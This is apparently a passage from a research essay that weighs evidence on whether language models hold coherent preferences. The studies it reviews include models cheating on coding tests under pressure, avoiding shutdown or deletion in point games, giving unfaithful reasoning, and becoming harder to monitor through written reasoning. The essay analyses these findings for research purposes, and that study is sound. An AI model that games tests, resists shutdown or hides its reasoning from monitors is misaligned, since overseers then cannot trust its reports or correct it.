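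Pressure increased cheating slightly overall, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing several hypotheses. In a later analysis of the three models that cheated, criticism for repeated failure raised the cheating rate from 68 to 86 percent, while a threat of shutdown made no difference. A model that responded only to the stakes would be unlikely to cheat more in response to criticism than to a threat of shutdown.

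When the prompt explained that the specification took priority and that reporting the conflict was acceptable, all seven models tested stopped cheating, across 280 attempts. Much of the cheating therefore depended on how the models understood the task. The two Claude models' perfect record could reflect an absolute limit, but it is weak evidence for one, because the only consequence of reporting the conflict was a failed test.

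Urgent wording affects even models that are unlikely to be calculating the value of waiting. *Under Pressure* (2026) examines a model with only 0.8 billion parameters on coding tasks. The language of taking shortcuts appeared in none of 20 runs with a calm prompt, 3 of 20 with an urgent prompt and 11 of 20 with a prompt that applied general pressure. The difference between calm and urgent could easily be chance, unlike the difference between calm and pressure. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), urgent prompts made nearly all models write shorter answers, with almost no change in accuracy on the easier tasks. Words about time can thus change how a model responds even when a slow answer has no penalty.

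The exact wording also matters. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tests three small models on factual questions with twelve ways of applying pressure. For one model, the failure rate ranged from 22 percentage points below the rate with the standard wording to 8 points above it. An experiment that announced a deadline in only one sentence could easily measure the effect of that sentence rather than the effect of the deadline itself.

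### An experiment that could settle the question

The best existing template for a fairer test is *Coopshift* (2026), which gives models the same scripted history of 40 rounds and asks for one decision in round 41. Some prompts describe this round as the last, and others give a 99 percent chance of another. The prospect of more rounds increased cooperation over a shared resource, hardly changed average contributions to a public good, and lowered claims in the traveller's dilemma, where high claims are cooperative. But the prompts with a likely next round also stated that others would see the models' actions and that the models should maximise long-run points, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of expecting more rounds.

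For the nuclear crises, researchers could take the race for minerals and write three versions. One would mention no deadline before turn 40. Another would end the game on turn 15. The last would mention that the mining permits expire on turn 15, but explain that they renew automatically and that play continues to turn 40. In every version, whoever held more territory on the final turn would win. The competing explanations predict different results for a model that is slightly behind on turn 15:

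| Explanation | No deadline | Enforced deadline | Deadline with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly threshold | Holds back | Strikes | Holds back |
| Absolute limit | Holds back | Holds back | Holds back |
| Response to urgent wording | Holds back | Strikes | Strikes |
| Response to the rest of the scenario | Same choice | Same choice | Same choice |

The prompt has to say that the deadline has no effect, because a model can't react to a rule it doesn't know about. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) shows how easily researchers can get this wrong. An earlier version of the work described models as knowing the latest point at which a repeated prisoner's dilemma could end, but every game lasted 15 rounds and nobody had told the models anything about the ending. They kept cooperating at rates of 89 to 95 percent through the last round, but we can't infer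 from this how they respond to a deadline.

Payne seems to have run some crises in which a stated deadline passed without consequence. Besides the minerals quotation from turn 40, the paper quotes Claude from turn 18 of the standoff, which was supposed to end on turn 12. It also mentions early runs of the first-strike scenario in which nobody enforced the deadline and GPT-5.2 de-escalated. But if the prompts were the same, GPT-5.2 had no information before turn 15 about whether the deadline would be enforced, so enforcement can't explain why it escalated by turn 5 in one set of games and held back in the other.

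A scripted history would put the model in the same position in each version of the test, and 100 runs of each version would measure the difference between any two to within about 14 percentage points. Researchers should repeat the test with several wordings, and ask separate copies of the model how likely it is to win if it waits and if it strikes. They should also run the test with the model slightly ahead. A player that is ahead and strongly averse to crossing the nuclear threshold has little to gain from a nuclear strike as time runs out, so if the model struck anyway, it would probably be reacting to the word "deadline".

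## Whether measured preferences are coherent and affect other behaviour

Explaining the crisis games by either a high threshold or an absolute limit assumes that the model ranks outcomes. If it does, its choices should stay consistent when the options change, and its preferences should have some effect on its behaviour even when it isn't asked to choose. Several recent studies have tested one or the other of these predictions, and most of the results are worse than the early work on utilities suggested.

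### Making one option better

If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. *Incoherent Values?* tests this with "ladders" of seven versions of an outcome. The researchers took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, changing the quality but not the quantity (for example, an excellent generator instead of a poor one). They dropped ladders that failed an audit by another model, which left 100.

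Each model then chose between every version and the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. One ladder and one of the 30 outcomes give seven win rates, which should never fall as the versions improve:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

The researchers tested ten models, six of them both with and without reasoning. On average, only 59.5 percent of the sequences passed. Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, at 80.1 percent. The models usually picked the better of two versions when comparing them directly. GPT-5.4 without reasoning did so 99.0 percent of the time, yet only 41.3 percent of its sequences passed. It could pick the improved version of an outcome as better but choose it over the same alternative less often than the earlier version.

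The inconsistency is real but smaller than the score makes it look. A sequence fails if any of its six steps goes down. If each step had an independent chance *e* of going down, the share of sequences passing would be (1 − *e*)⁶. The average score corresponds to an *e* of about 8 percent, and Opus 4.6's to less than 4 percent. The models also had the order roughly right. For about 95 percent of ladders, a version's position helped to predict choices the researchers had left out of the fitting.

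A sequence also passes if the model's choice never changes. This is appropriate because some alternatives are so good or so bad that no version of the outcome would change the choice. But it means a model can also get a high score by ignoring the differences between versions. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had a reliable trend in only 58 percent of its sequences, the lowest share of all. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning had a reliable trend in 86 percent, although its score was only 25.3 percent.

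The same problem affects the finding that reasoning helps. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points, but it also reduced each model's share of sequences with a reliable trend, so some of the gain may come from more one-sided choices. Reasoning lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5 to 70.7 percent.

### Threats to the model itself

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested whether models are coherent in how they trade points against consequences for themselves. A model aims to maximise its points by picking 1, 2 or 3, and scores the number it picks. In five versions of the game, picking 3 also brings a penalty: less computing power, restricted capabilities, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In a sixth, picking 2 earns free time. The researchers varied the intensity of the penalty or reward from 0 to 10 and collected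 50 answers at each level. Eight models each played all six versions, giving 48 combinations.

Only 5 of the 48 combinations showed what Mikaelson and her co-authors count as meaningful coherence. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up points gradually as the restrictions on its capabilities became more severe. In the other four, the model's behaviour changed sharply at some level. Another 17 combinations showed a weak trade-off, and 26 showed none.

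A model that always picks 3 counts as having no trade-off, but its preferences may still be coherent. The prompt told it to maximise points, and a model whose only preference is for points would consistently ignore every threat. Claude Opus 4.1 ignored nearly everything except deletion, which it avoided at every level above zero, and this ranking is unusual but coherent.

The "weak" results are also stronger than that label suggests. To count as coherent, a model's choices had to move in one direction at every step from 0 to 10. With 50 answers per level, chance will often produce a small reversal. A model whose rate of picking 3 fell evenly from 100 percent to zero would fail this test more often than not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from always picking 3 to never picking it in four categories that the study classes as weak. A fairer summary is that 22 of the 48 combinations responded to intensity,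 many of them irregularly, and 26 showed no sign that the threat or reward affected the model's choices.

Mikaelson and her co-authors also considered whether models avoided deletion only to keep scoring in later rounds. They added a sentence saying this was the final round, which should have removed that reason. They call the resulting patterns paradoxical and inconsistent with pure strategic calculation, but they collected only 10 answers per level.

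### Why the studies disagree about capability

Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence rises with capability, and *Incoherent Values?* found that it does not. The studies measured different things:

| Study | What models chose between | What counted as coherent | Relation to capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Pairs from 500 varied outcomes | One set of utilities predicts unseen choices, with few cycles | Rises |
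| Wang and colleagues | Questions or tasks they then had to do | Few cycles | Rises for questions, unclear for work tasks |
| *Incoherent Values?* | Seven versions of an outcome and fixed alternatives | A better version never does worse | No clear rise |
| Mikaelson and colleagues | Points and threats of growing severity | A steady change or a single switch | Mixed |

Two outcomes drawn from a varied list usually differ widely in value, so a rough ranking is enough to predict most choices and avoid most cycles. Neighbouring versions on a ladder are close in value, so small effects of wording can reverse their order. More capable models could therefore easily have a better rough ranking without ordering neighbouring versions more reliably.

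The range of models matters too. Mazeika and colleagues' 23 models differed widely in ability, whereas the claim in *Incoherent Values?* depends heavily on three sizes of GPT-5.4, with the middle size scoring highest of the three. As the researchers point out, developers now often train small models on the output of large ones, so size is a poor guide to what a model has learned. Their best evidence from outside the GPT-5.4 family is Llama 3.1 8B, an older and much weaker model that scored 60.0 percent, slightly above full-size GPT-5.4 with reasoning. But Opus 4.6, one of the most capable models in the study, scored highest overall. The study gives good reason to doubt that coherence rises steadily with capability, but it used so few models, and a score that flat sequences can raise, that there is little reason to conclude the two are unrelated.

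Results from Mikaelson and her co-authors don't settle the matter. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed no trade-offs in any category, while Gemini 2.5 Pro showed them in all six. But GPT-5 showed them in three, and the older GPT-4o showed them in all six.

Models choose much more consistently when the options differ only in number. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices about saving different numbers of people or animals. Within a single group, such as giant pandas, the correlation between the number saved and the fitted utility averaged 0.9998. Fitting hides some reversals, so this isn't directly comparable with the ladder scores, but it suggests that models are least consistent when they have to judge quality from a description.

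### What models report about their own trade-offs

We might also expect a model with a preference to describe it correctly. Yamin and colleagues, whose method separates a model's beliefs from its preferences in medical decisions, also asked models how they weighed a missed illness against a false alarm. The models could diagnose illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The choices implied by a model's reported weights and its own probability estimates matched 24 to 58 percent of its actual decisions, depending on the model. Using weights inferred from the decisions instead raised the match to 61 to 82 percent. In general, the models reported putting more weight on missed illness than their decisions showed.

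The comparison favours the inferred costs, since Yamin and colleagues appear to have fitted them to the same decisions they then tried to match. In some settings the models deferred almost every time, and a very low cost for deferring will reproduce that without explaining much. In a better test, Yamin and colleagues used the inferred costs to predict something new: how much each model's decisions should improve when a prompt told it which costs to apply. The predicted and actual improvements correlated at 0.56, so the inferred preferences had some predictive value beyond the original choices.

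They did less well when the prompt supplied a probability instead. Even when that probability was the model's own estimate from a separate conversation, adding it made the model defer less, as though it now saw a greater downside to deferring. The patient and the consequences were the same. Writing down the probability would not change a fixed preference, but the number may have led the model to treat the decision as its own to make, or simply prompted it to do the calculation.

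*Alignment Revisited* finds that the probability of a model following a given principle differs between a general question and concrete cases, by about 0.36 on average for both GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of these differences are not inconsistencies. A model may approve of sacrificing one life to save five but be less willing to have a car hit two people to spare five, because the stakes have changed. Another general question asks whether people put looks before money in choosing a partner, which tests the model's beliefs about people rather than its own preferences.

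### Offering models what they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman designed the most direct test of whether measured preferences affect other behaviour. They first asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, to choose between pairs of outcomes. These involved saving people of different religions or nationalities, saving animals of different species, or political policies. Utilities fitted to some of the choices predicted 94.4 percent of the held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 percent for every model and type of outcome.

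The researchers then offered these outcomes as rewards. They asked a model to write an entry for a competition and told it that a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the entry won. The two versions of the prompt differed only in that outcome, which came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. The four tasks were persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on what went wrong in an incident, and translations from Chinese. Three other models judged each pair of entries without seeing the rewards.

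More than half of the 8,400 pairs were ties. In the rest, the entry written for the preferred reward won 51.2 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the preferred reward. Turning on reasoning for the essays made no difference.

A null result like this is only interesting if the test could have detected a difference, so Zhou and Ackerman tried other changes to the prompt:

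| Comparison | First version's win rate | Reliable effect in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred or less preferred reward | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Plea for maximum effort or no plea | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The models also wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the study, gives the example of research into bioweapons that target ethnic groups. After the researchers removed refusals, entries written for the harmful cause won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries with no stated outcome. A sentence about the sponsor's plans could therefore change the quality of the writing enough for the judges to tell, but the models' own rankings made no detectable difference.

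That is a serious problem for anyone who infers from a table of utilities that a model is motivated to bring about the outcomes ranked highest. Some of the rankings are troubling, such as those that value people in sub-Saharan Africa far above people in western Europe, but the study found no sign that such rankings influence how well a model writes. It did not include the most capable models available, which the researchers attributed to cost.

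### Advice, refusals and test scores

Models' measured preferences predict some of their other behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues had five unnamed models from two companies compare 72 possible recipients of donations. The rankings were stable across two ways of measuring them, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models which of two recipients a user should give money to. The advice closely followed the models' preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, and the models refused more often when the recipients ranked low.

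Asking a model for advice about a donation, however, is similar to asking which charity it prefers. A model that associates one charity with good things will favour it in both cases, so the correlation between its answers doesn't require it to want the charity to succeed. The correlation still matters to users, who may not know that the model's ranking is shaping the advice they get.

The results were weaker for task performance. Slama and colleagues gave the models reading questions and told them that correct answers would let a user donate prize money to a named recipient. Two models were more accurate when working for recipients they preferred, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. The largest gains were tiny, with one model's accuracy rising from 88.9 percent for its least preferred recipients to 89.5 percent for its most preferred. On longer tasks that required software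 tools, the researchers found no effect in any model, but they tested only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small one.

They offer two explanations. Training may have made models so eager to help that their preferences hardly affect the quality of their work, or the preferences may be learned associations strong enough to produce a ranking but too shallow to affect much else. If the first explanation is right, preferences could have more effect wherever a model has less pressure to be helpful.

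*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more positive result. Models tended to do better, as judged by another model, on tasks they said they were more motivated to do. But the tasks varied along with the motivation, and *Do LLMs Have Desires?* points out in reply that a model may report enthusiasm for a task because it is good at that kind of work. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the reward.

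### Whether effort is a fair test

Zhou and Ackerman found that entries written for preferred rewards did no better than entries written under a plain prompt, with a win rate of 48.6 percent. A plea for effort easily beat the plain prompt, so the models were capable of better work and didn't produce it for the reward. This partly answers defenders of model preferences who say the models were already working as well as they would for any reward.

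But being able to do better differs from having a reason to. Suppose extra care raises the chance of winning the competition by Δ, the funded outcome is worth U to the model, and the care costs it c. The extra care is worthwhile when

Δ × U > c

For a person, the burden of effort, c, is considerable because effort is tiring and takes time. If writing carefully is almost no burden for a model, then any outcome with a positive value is reason enough to try, and the model will work as hard to save one jellyfish as to save sixty pandas. Fitted utilities rank the outcomes but don't show which ones have positive value for the model. In three of the four sets, even the lowest-ranked outcomes involved saving a life.

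On this account, rewards should matter mainly when the model would rather the outcome did not happen, which makes U negative. There is some weak evidence for this. Where the gap in utility between the two rewards was largest, the preferred reward won 57.3 percent of the time. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* attributes this to the political policies, where models seem to have done worse work for the policies they ranked low. The poor work for harmful causes also fits this account. However, a larger gap in utility did not reliably predict a larger advantage within the policies or any other set.

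If effort takes so little from a model, the plea for it may have worked by changing how the model interpreted the task. With the plea, incident reports grew by about 66 words and essays by about 17, and the models used rarer vocabulary. A model that had been writing an ordinary good essay, because that is what people usually want, might now write a more elaborate one. In earlier trials on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, where the task was already clear, a strong plea did not improve scores.

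Researchers could separate the two accounts by making effort scarce. They could give a model a fixed number of words or attempts to divide between two entries, one for a reward it ranks high and one for a reward it ranks low. A model that cared about the outcomes should give more to the first, even if effort were otherwise no burden to it. A comparison with people would also be useful. Nobody has checked whether human writers produce noticeably better essays for their favourite charity than for one they like less, and professionals might write about equally well for both.

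The models may also have doubted that any sponsor existed, in which case the reward would have mattered very little to them. The researchers reply that harmful outcomes affected the writing under the same framing, and that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. The rarity of suspicion is useful evidence. The effect of harmful outcomes is less useful, because training against harmful requests could make a model write badly when harm comes up, whether or not it believed the sponsor existed.

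Another reason not to apply the null result directly to the crisis games is that those games concern which action a model chooses, while Zhou and Ackerman measured how well a model performs an action it has been given. A preference could guide which action a model chooses, as it seemed to in Wang and colleagues' experiments, without affecting how well the model performs an assigned one.

### Preferences that people construct

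Human preferences are not perfectly coherent either. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets like these:

- a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1;
- a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2.

The first bet pays $3.95 on average and the second $3.94. Many people chose the safer bet when they had to pick one, but put a higher price on the riskier bet when asked what each was worth. No single ranking fits both answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversal among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. One explanation is that people focus more on the size of the prize when naming a price and more on the odds when choosing. Many psychologists have concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for it, instead of recalling one they already have.

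Models respond to some of the same cues as people. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium option when the prompt presented the purchase as a pleasure rather than as practical. Describing the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect. Paying with a gift card instead of a current account had the smallest, although similar changes affect people considerably.

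This is a good reply to anyone who demands near-perfect coherence before attributing preferences to a model, since people would fail that test too. The two bets are almost equal, but people also reverse themselves when the options are less evenly matched. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72 percent of people chose a certain outcome over a gamble when the description counted lives saved, but only 22 percent did when it counted deaths. Reasoning in Japanese changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's launch rate by a similar amount.

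We also have a great deal of evidence about people's preferences from outside the laboratory. If someone has taken a worse job to live near the sea, we don't doubt that they prefer living there merely because their survey answers vary from day to day. Models have little record of this kind, so incoherent answers leave more room for doubt about their preferences. The second test, whether preferences influence other behaviour, is therefore more important than the first.

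### From one game to another

For strategic personas, the most relevant influence is from one strategic setting to another. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) studied three games in which one player's interests can conflict with those of the group or the environment. Players contribute to a public good in the first game, must together avert a shared risk in the second, and draw on a common resource in the third.

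For each game, they estimated how much weight a model gave to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Mistakes can look like preferences. For example, a player may seem selfish because it looks only one round ahead. The method therefore estimates the preferences together with planning, discounting of later rounds, a habit of repeating the last move and occasional random choices. They then measured the same preferences separately with 15 standard tests from behavioural economics.

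The standard tests did not consistently predict how the models played, but estimates from one game had some predictive value in the others. If this carries over to nuclear crises, a model's ranking of the possible outcomes of a crisis would be a poor guide to how it will play, and its behaviour in a different crisis would be a better one.

The transfer between games is not yet evidence that the preferences belong to the models, because Abels and colleagues gave the models the same 24 profiles in every game. Some profiles told the models to care about the environment, for example. A model that follows its profile will carry the same priorities from game to game, whatever it would do without one. Payne's leaders also had profiles, so the same doubt would apply if a style carried over to new crises with the same leaders.

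## What stated reasoning and internal activity show about the cause of a choice

A model that keeps the same priorities across games may be ranking outcomes or just following its profile, and its moves can look the same either way. On the stricter account of preference, which Hausman defends for people, something inside the chooser must evaluate the options and help cause the choice. Researchers have looked for such an evaluation in the reasoning models write before acting, in their reports about themselves, and in their network activity.

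### The reasoning in the crisis games

The three models in the crisis games wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, or nearly 1,200 per choice. Payne asks whether this text guided the choices or merely justified them. Part of his answer is that a model wrote its assessment and forecast before choosing a move, so it could not "peek ahead" to the decision.

The order is weaker evidence that reasoning led to the choice in the final phase, where the model chose its action and explained it in the same response. Payne's description lists the action before the explanation. If the models wrote in that order, they gave their fullest reasons after stating the action.

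Payne also points out that better forecasters won more. Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149, and the models finished the tournament in that order. But with only three models, the two orders would match by chance one time in six. A model that is better at strategy could also forecast and choose well even if its written forecasts didn't affect its choices.

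His other evidence is that Claude's stated reasons for stopping at threats against cities match where it stopped, and that the gaps between signals and actions follow patterns. An explanation written alongside a move will usually match the move, whether or not the explanation influenced it. The patterns show that the choices weren't random, but the stated reasoning may still have had no effect on them.

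As counterevidence, Payne cites GPT-5.2's games without a deadline, in which it described its position as deteriorating but still held back. He thinks its actions didn't match its reasoning in those games but did under a deadline. This assumes GPT-5.2 should have wanted to win above all. In one of the games without a deadline, it wrote, "I will not initiate a nuclear spiral when conventional responses remain available." If a player cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about territory, that reasoning implies holding back even while losing ground.

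In some other cases, a model's stated reasoning is harder to reconcile with what it did next. In its game against itself, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" but threatened the other side's cities on the same turn. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's bluffs might conceal a coming strategic strike, yet forecast only a nuclear threat. Payne treats this as a failure to use what Gemini had noticed, but GPT-5.2 did choose a threat, as Gemini had forecast, and an accident turned it into all-out war.

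Payne's design would make it easy to test more directly whether a model's forecast guides its moves. Each phase passes its text to the next, so a researcher could take a real turn, change the forecast from the opponent backing down to the opponent attacking, and run the decision again many times. If the moves stayed the same, the forecast was not guiding them.

### Why reasoning written first may not be the cause

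A prompt that describes retreat as a humiliation may make a model more likely both to write belligerent reasoning and to choose a belligerent move. Even though the reasoning comes first, deleting it might not change the move, because both came from the same prompt.

Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects what determined the answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes the standard tests. Researchers can ask for the answer with no reasoning, or replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning was probably unnecessary. They can also insert a mistake into the reasoning, which should affect the answer if the model relies on that reasoning. Another test is to paraphrase the reasoning, which should leave the answer unchanged.

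Another kind of experiment tests whether a model mentions an influence planted in its prompt. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), an Anthropic team added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question can also change a model's answer without changing its stated reasons. If a model strongly favours whichever option comes first, someone reading its reasoning might therefore never learn about this bias.

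Models trained to reason at length seem to state their reasoning more faithfully than other models. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three of them, including DeepSeek R1, were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, though it used only hints about the user's opinion and a single set of questions. Reviews disagree about the effect of model size. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* summarises an influential set of early tests as finding larger models generally more faithful, while *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that they found the reverse. The original 2023 paper found less faithful reasoning in larger models on most of its tasks, which supports the second summary.

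*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites work showing that models may go on reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. Reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model can't do the task without it, as in long multiplication, where later steps use the results of earlier ones. In a crisis, a model may be able to pick a plausible move from 30 options without writing anything, so faithful reasoning in mathematics is weak evidence that reasoning in the war games is faithful.

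Stated reasoning can still affect a model's choice. Smolin and Wilder found that about half the variation in models' probability estimates depended on which piece of reasoning came before them, and an instruction to reason in English made Claude Sonnet 4.6 much more likely to launch. But reasoning that influences a choice can still be a poor explanation of it. For example, a paragraph that argues for patience in an angry tone might lead to an attack because of the tone.

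The test in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) is probably the most useful one for the crises. It changes the factor in the prompt that the model's reasoning identifies as decisive, then checks whether the behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. When GPT-5.2 struck in the race for minerals, it gave the lack of any future turn as a reason. If this reasoning explains the choice, adding more turns should make the model hold back, while changing details it never mentioned, such as the order of the listed moves, should make no difference.

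Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A newer model could play the crisis games in the same style and leave much less evidence of how it chose.

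### What models can report about themselves

Asking a model why it held back is only useful if its reports are accurate, and checking them requires knowing the right answer in advance. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by inserting a known concept into the model's internal activity. The researchers record the pattern of activity that goes with the concept, add it to the network while the model is processing something unrelated, and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual.

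Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time at the most effective settings, and almost never reported one when none was present. The paper concludes that models have a limited, functional kind of introspective awareness. It also warns that much of what looks like introspection is an illusion, and that the test is unlike anything models encounter in ordinary use.

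Suppose we think a model is equally likely to have a hidden aim or not, and that it would report a real aim 20 percent of the time and never invent one. A denial would then lower the probability of a hidden aim only from 50 percent to about 44 percent. The reporting rate for hidden aims could be quite different from the rate for planted concepts, but until someone has measured it, a denial should offer little reassurance.

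In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers plant a concept, such as bread, in a model during one turn and remove it before asking about it in the next. This helps address the objection that planting the concept simply makes the model more likely to write "bread". The visible conversation is the same with or without the planted concept, yet under some prompts the model's answers carry information about whether there was one and which it was. The paper's explanation is that a trace of the concept persists in the network's record of the earlier turn and later processing reads it.

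*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires a model's report of its internal state to be accurate and causally dependent on that state, not inferred from the model's own odd output. The model must also form a representation of the state and report from that, rather than put the state into words directly. The study changed the network's activity while keeping the visible text fixed, and found evidence that the reports changed accordingly. It interprets the results as a functional form of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking.

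These experiments plant passing thoughts, whereas a strategic persona would be a lasting tendency. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett and colleagues tested something closer to such a tendency. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between things like flats and holidays according to randomly generated weights on attributes such as quiet surroundings and natural light. The models learned from examples of choices, but could then report the weights with some accuracy, and further training improved their reports.

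This result makes it harder to dismiss every self-report as invention. But Yamin and colleagues found that when nobody had deliberately trained how much weight models gave each factor, the models' reports of those weights poorly predicted their medical decisions. The reliability of a model's account of why it avoids nuclear war could match either result.

### Finding a direction and changing it

Measuring a model's internal activity avoids relying on what it writes. As the model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains this with an imaginary network of three neurons, and we can use a similar network to think about threats.

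Suppose the average activations are (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) when the model writes threats and (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) when it writes offers of talks. Subtracting the second list from the first gives (0.8, 0, 0.2), a direction from talks towards threats. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) gives the general formulas, which in simplified notation are

v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

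new activations = old activations + α × v

The number α sets the strength of the change. A positive α pushes the model towards the trait, and a negative one pushes it away. In steering, researchers apply the change at one layer while the model is running and see whether its choices shift. They should also try a random direction of the same size to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect.

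Steering is necessary because a direction can track a choice without causing it, just as a thermometer tracks a room's temperature without heating the room. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which adding or subtracting directions changed the moves a model predicted, so the method has worked for at least some game-like choices.

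Chen, Arditi and colleagues applied this approach to character traits in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They had models answer questions under prompts that encouraged or discouraged a trait, such as evil or sycophancy, and took the difference in average activations between the two. Adding the resulting direction to a model's activations made the trait stronger. When they fine-tuned models on various datasets, the shift in activations along a trait's direction correlated with the change in that trait at 0.76 to 0.97. The same approach could plausibly yield a direction for hawkishness, but it would capture a style of behaviour rather than a ranking of outcomes.

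Emotions might also explain a deadline shift. Gilg and colleagues describe work by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) that found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity and showed that they shape what the model writes. If something like desperation grew stronger as a deadline approached, it might produce the shift without changing how the model ranked outcomes.

### A direction for preference

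The most relevant experiment is Gilg and colleagues' own, because they looked for a direction that tracks what a model chooses. They fitted utilities to Gemma 3 27B's choices between tasks, then looked at its activations at the end of each task description. From 4,000 tasks, they learned a set of weights, *w*, that predicts a task's utility from the activations, *x*:

predicted utility = *w* · *x* + *b*

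Here *w* · *x* means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results, and *b* is a constant. The weights form the direction. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87, so they accounted for about three quarters of the variation. On topics left out of the fitting, the correlation was 0.83. In the larger Qwen 3.5 122B, the correlations were 0.94 on new tasks and 0.87 on left-out topics.

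A direction could predict preferences just by tracking which subjects the model usually likes. To check this, Gilg and colleagues trained the same kind of predictor on a separate model that represents the content of a text, and it predicted the preferences less well. They also changed the model's preferences with prompts such as "you adore cheese". The change in the direction's score for tasks about cheese then had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the model's choices.

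The evil persona was a harder test. The figures below are each predictor's score for harmful tasks minus its score for harmless tasks on the same topics, so a negative number means the harmless tasks scored higher. The two rows use different scales, so only the signs and the changes along each row can be compared.

| Predictor | Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 |
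| Separate text model | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The direction in Gemma gave the opposite result when the character changed, but the separate model, given the same conversations, did not. The direction therefore seems to track how the current character values a task as well as what the task is about.

Gilg and colleagues then steered Gemma by adding the direction to its activations on the words of one task and subtracting it from those on the words of the other. As the amount added went from −6 to +6 percent of the activations' usual size, the chance that Gemma chose the task receiving it rose from about 1 percent to about 99 percent. The effect was similar when one task was harmful and the other harmless. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

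This is the best evidence so far for the stricter account of preference. Gilg and colleagues fitted the direction to Gemma's activity as it read one task at a time, so it is unlikely that the direction only marks which of two options the model is about to pick. It looks like an evaluation that exists before the choice and can determine it.

But the direction may represent something broader than an evaluation of tasks, such as approval, which the model uses both to choose tasks and to judge claims. It also gives true statements higher scores than false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma. Gilg and colleagues mention a study of another model that found a single direction influencing judgements of value, sentiment and truth.

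### What a causal direction would prove

A direction that controls choices shows how the network makes them, but the preference could still belong to a character. When Gilg and colleagues steered six other personas along the direction they had found with the Assistant, the chance of choosing the favoured task rose from about 5 to about 95 percent on average. The direction also predicted the evil persona's preferences, with a correlation of 0.24. That accounts for only 6 percent of the variation, but assuming that the persona shared the Assistant's preferences would have given a correlation of −0.15.

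So the personas appear to share some internal mechanisms but use them to rank tasks differently. In open-ended conversations, strengthening the direction seemed to make the evil persona more evil but did not make the Assistant measurably evil. This is consistent with the lack of clear evidence that all the personas share a preference.

An internal direction can also control a choice that few people would say a model cares about. In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026), three models usually chose the programming language Python and its NumPy library when the prompt left the choice open. Adding a direction to the models' activations shifted them towards alternatives, and in CodeGemma 7B it often determined the choice almost completely. The models' usual choices could be no more than a habit of using common tools. Gilg and colleagues' result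 is more impressive because one direction covers many subjects and follows changes in what the model prefers.

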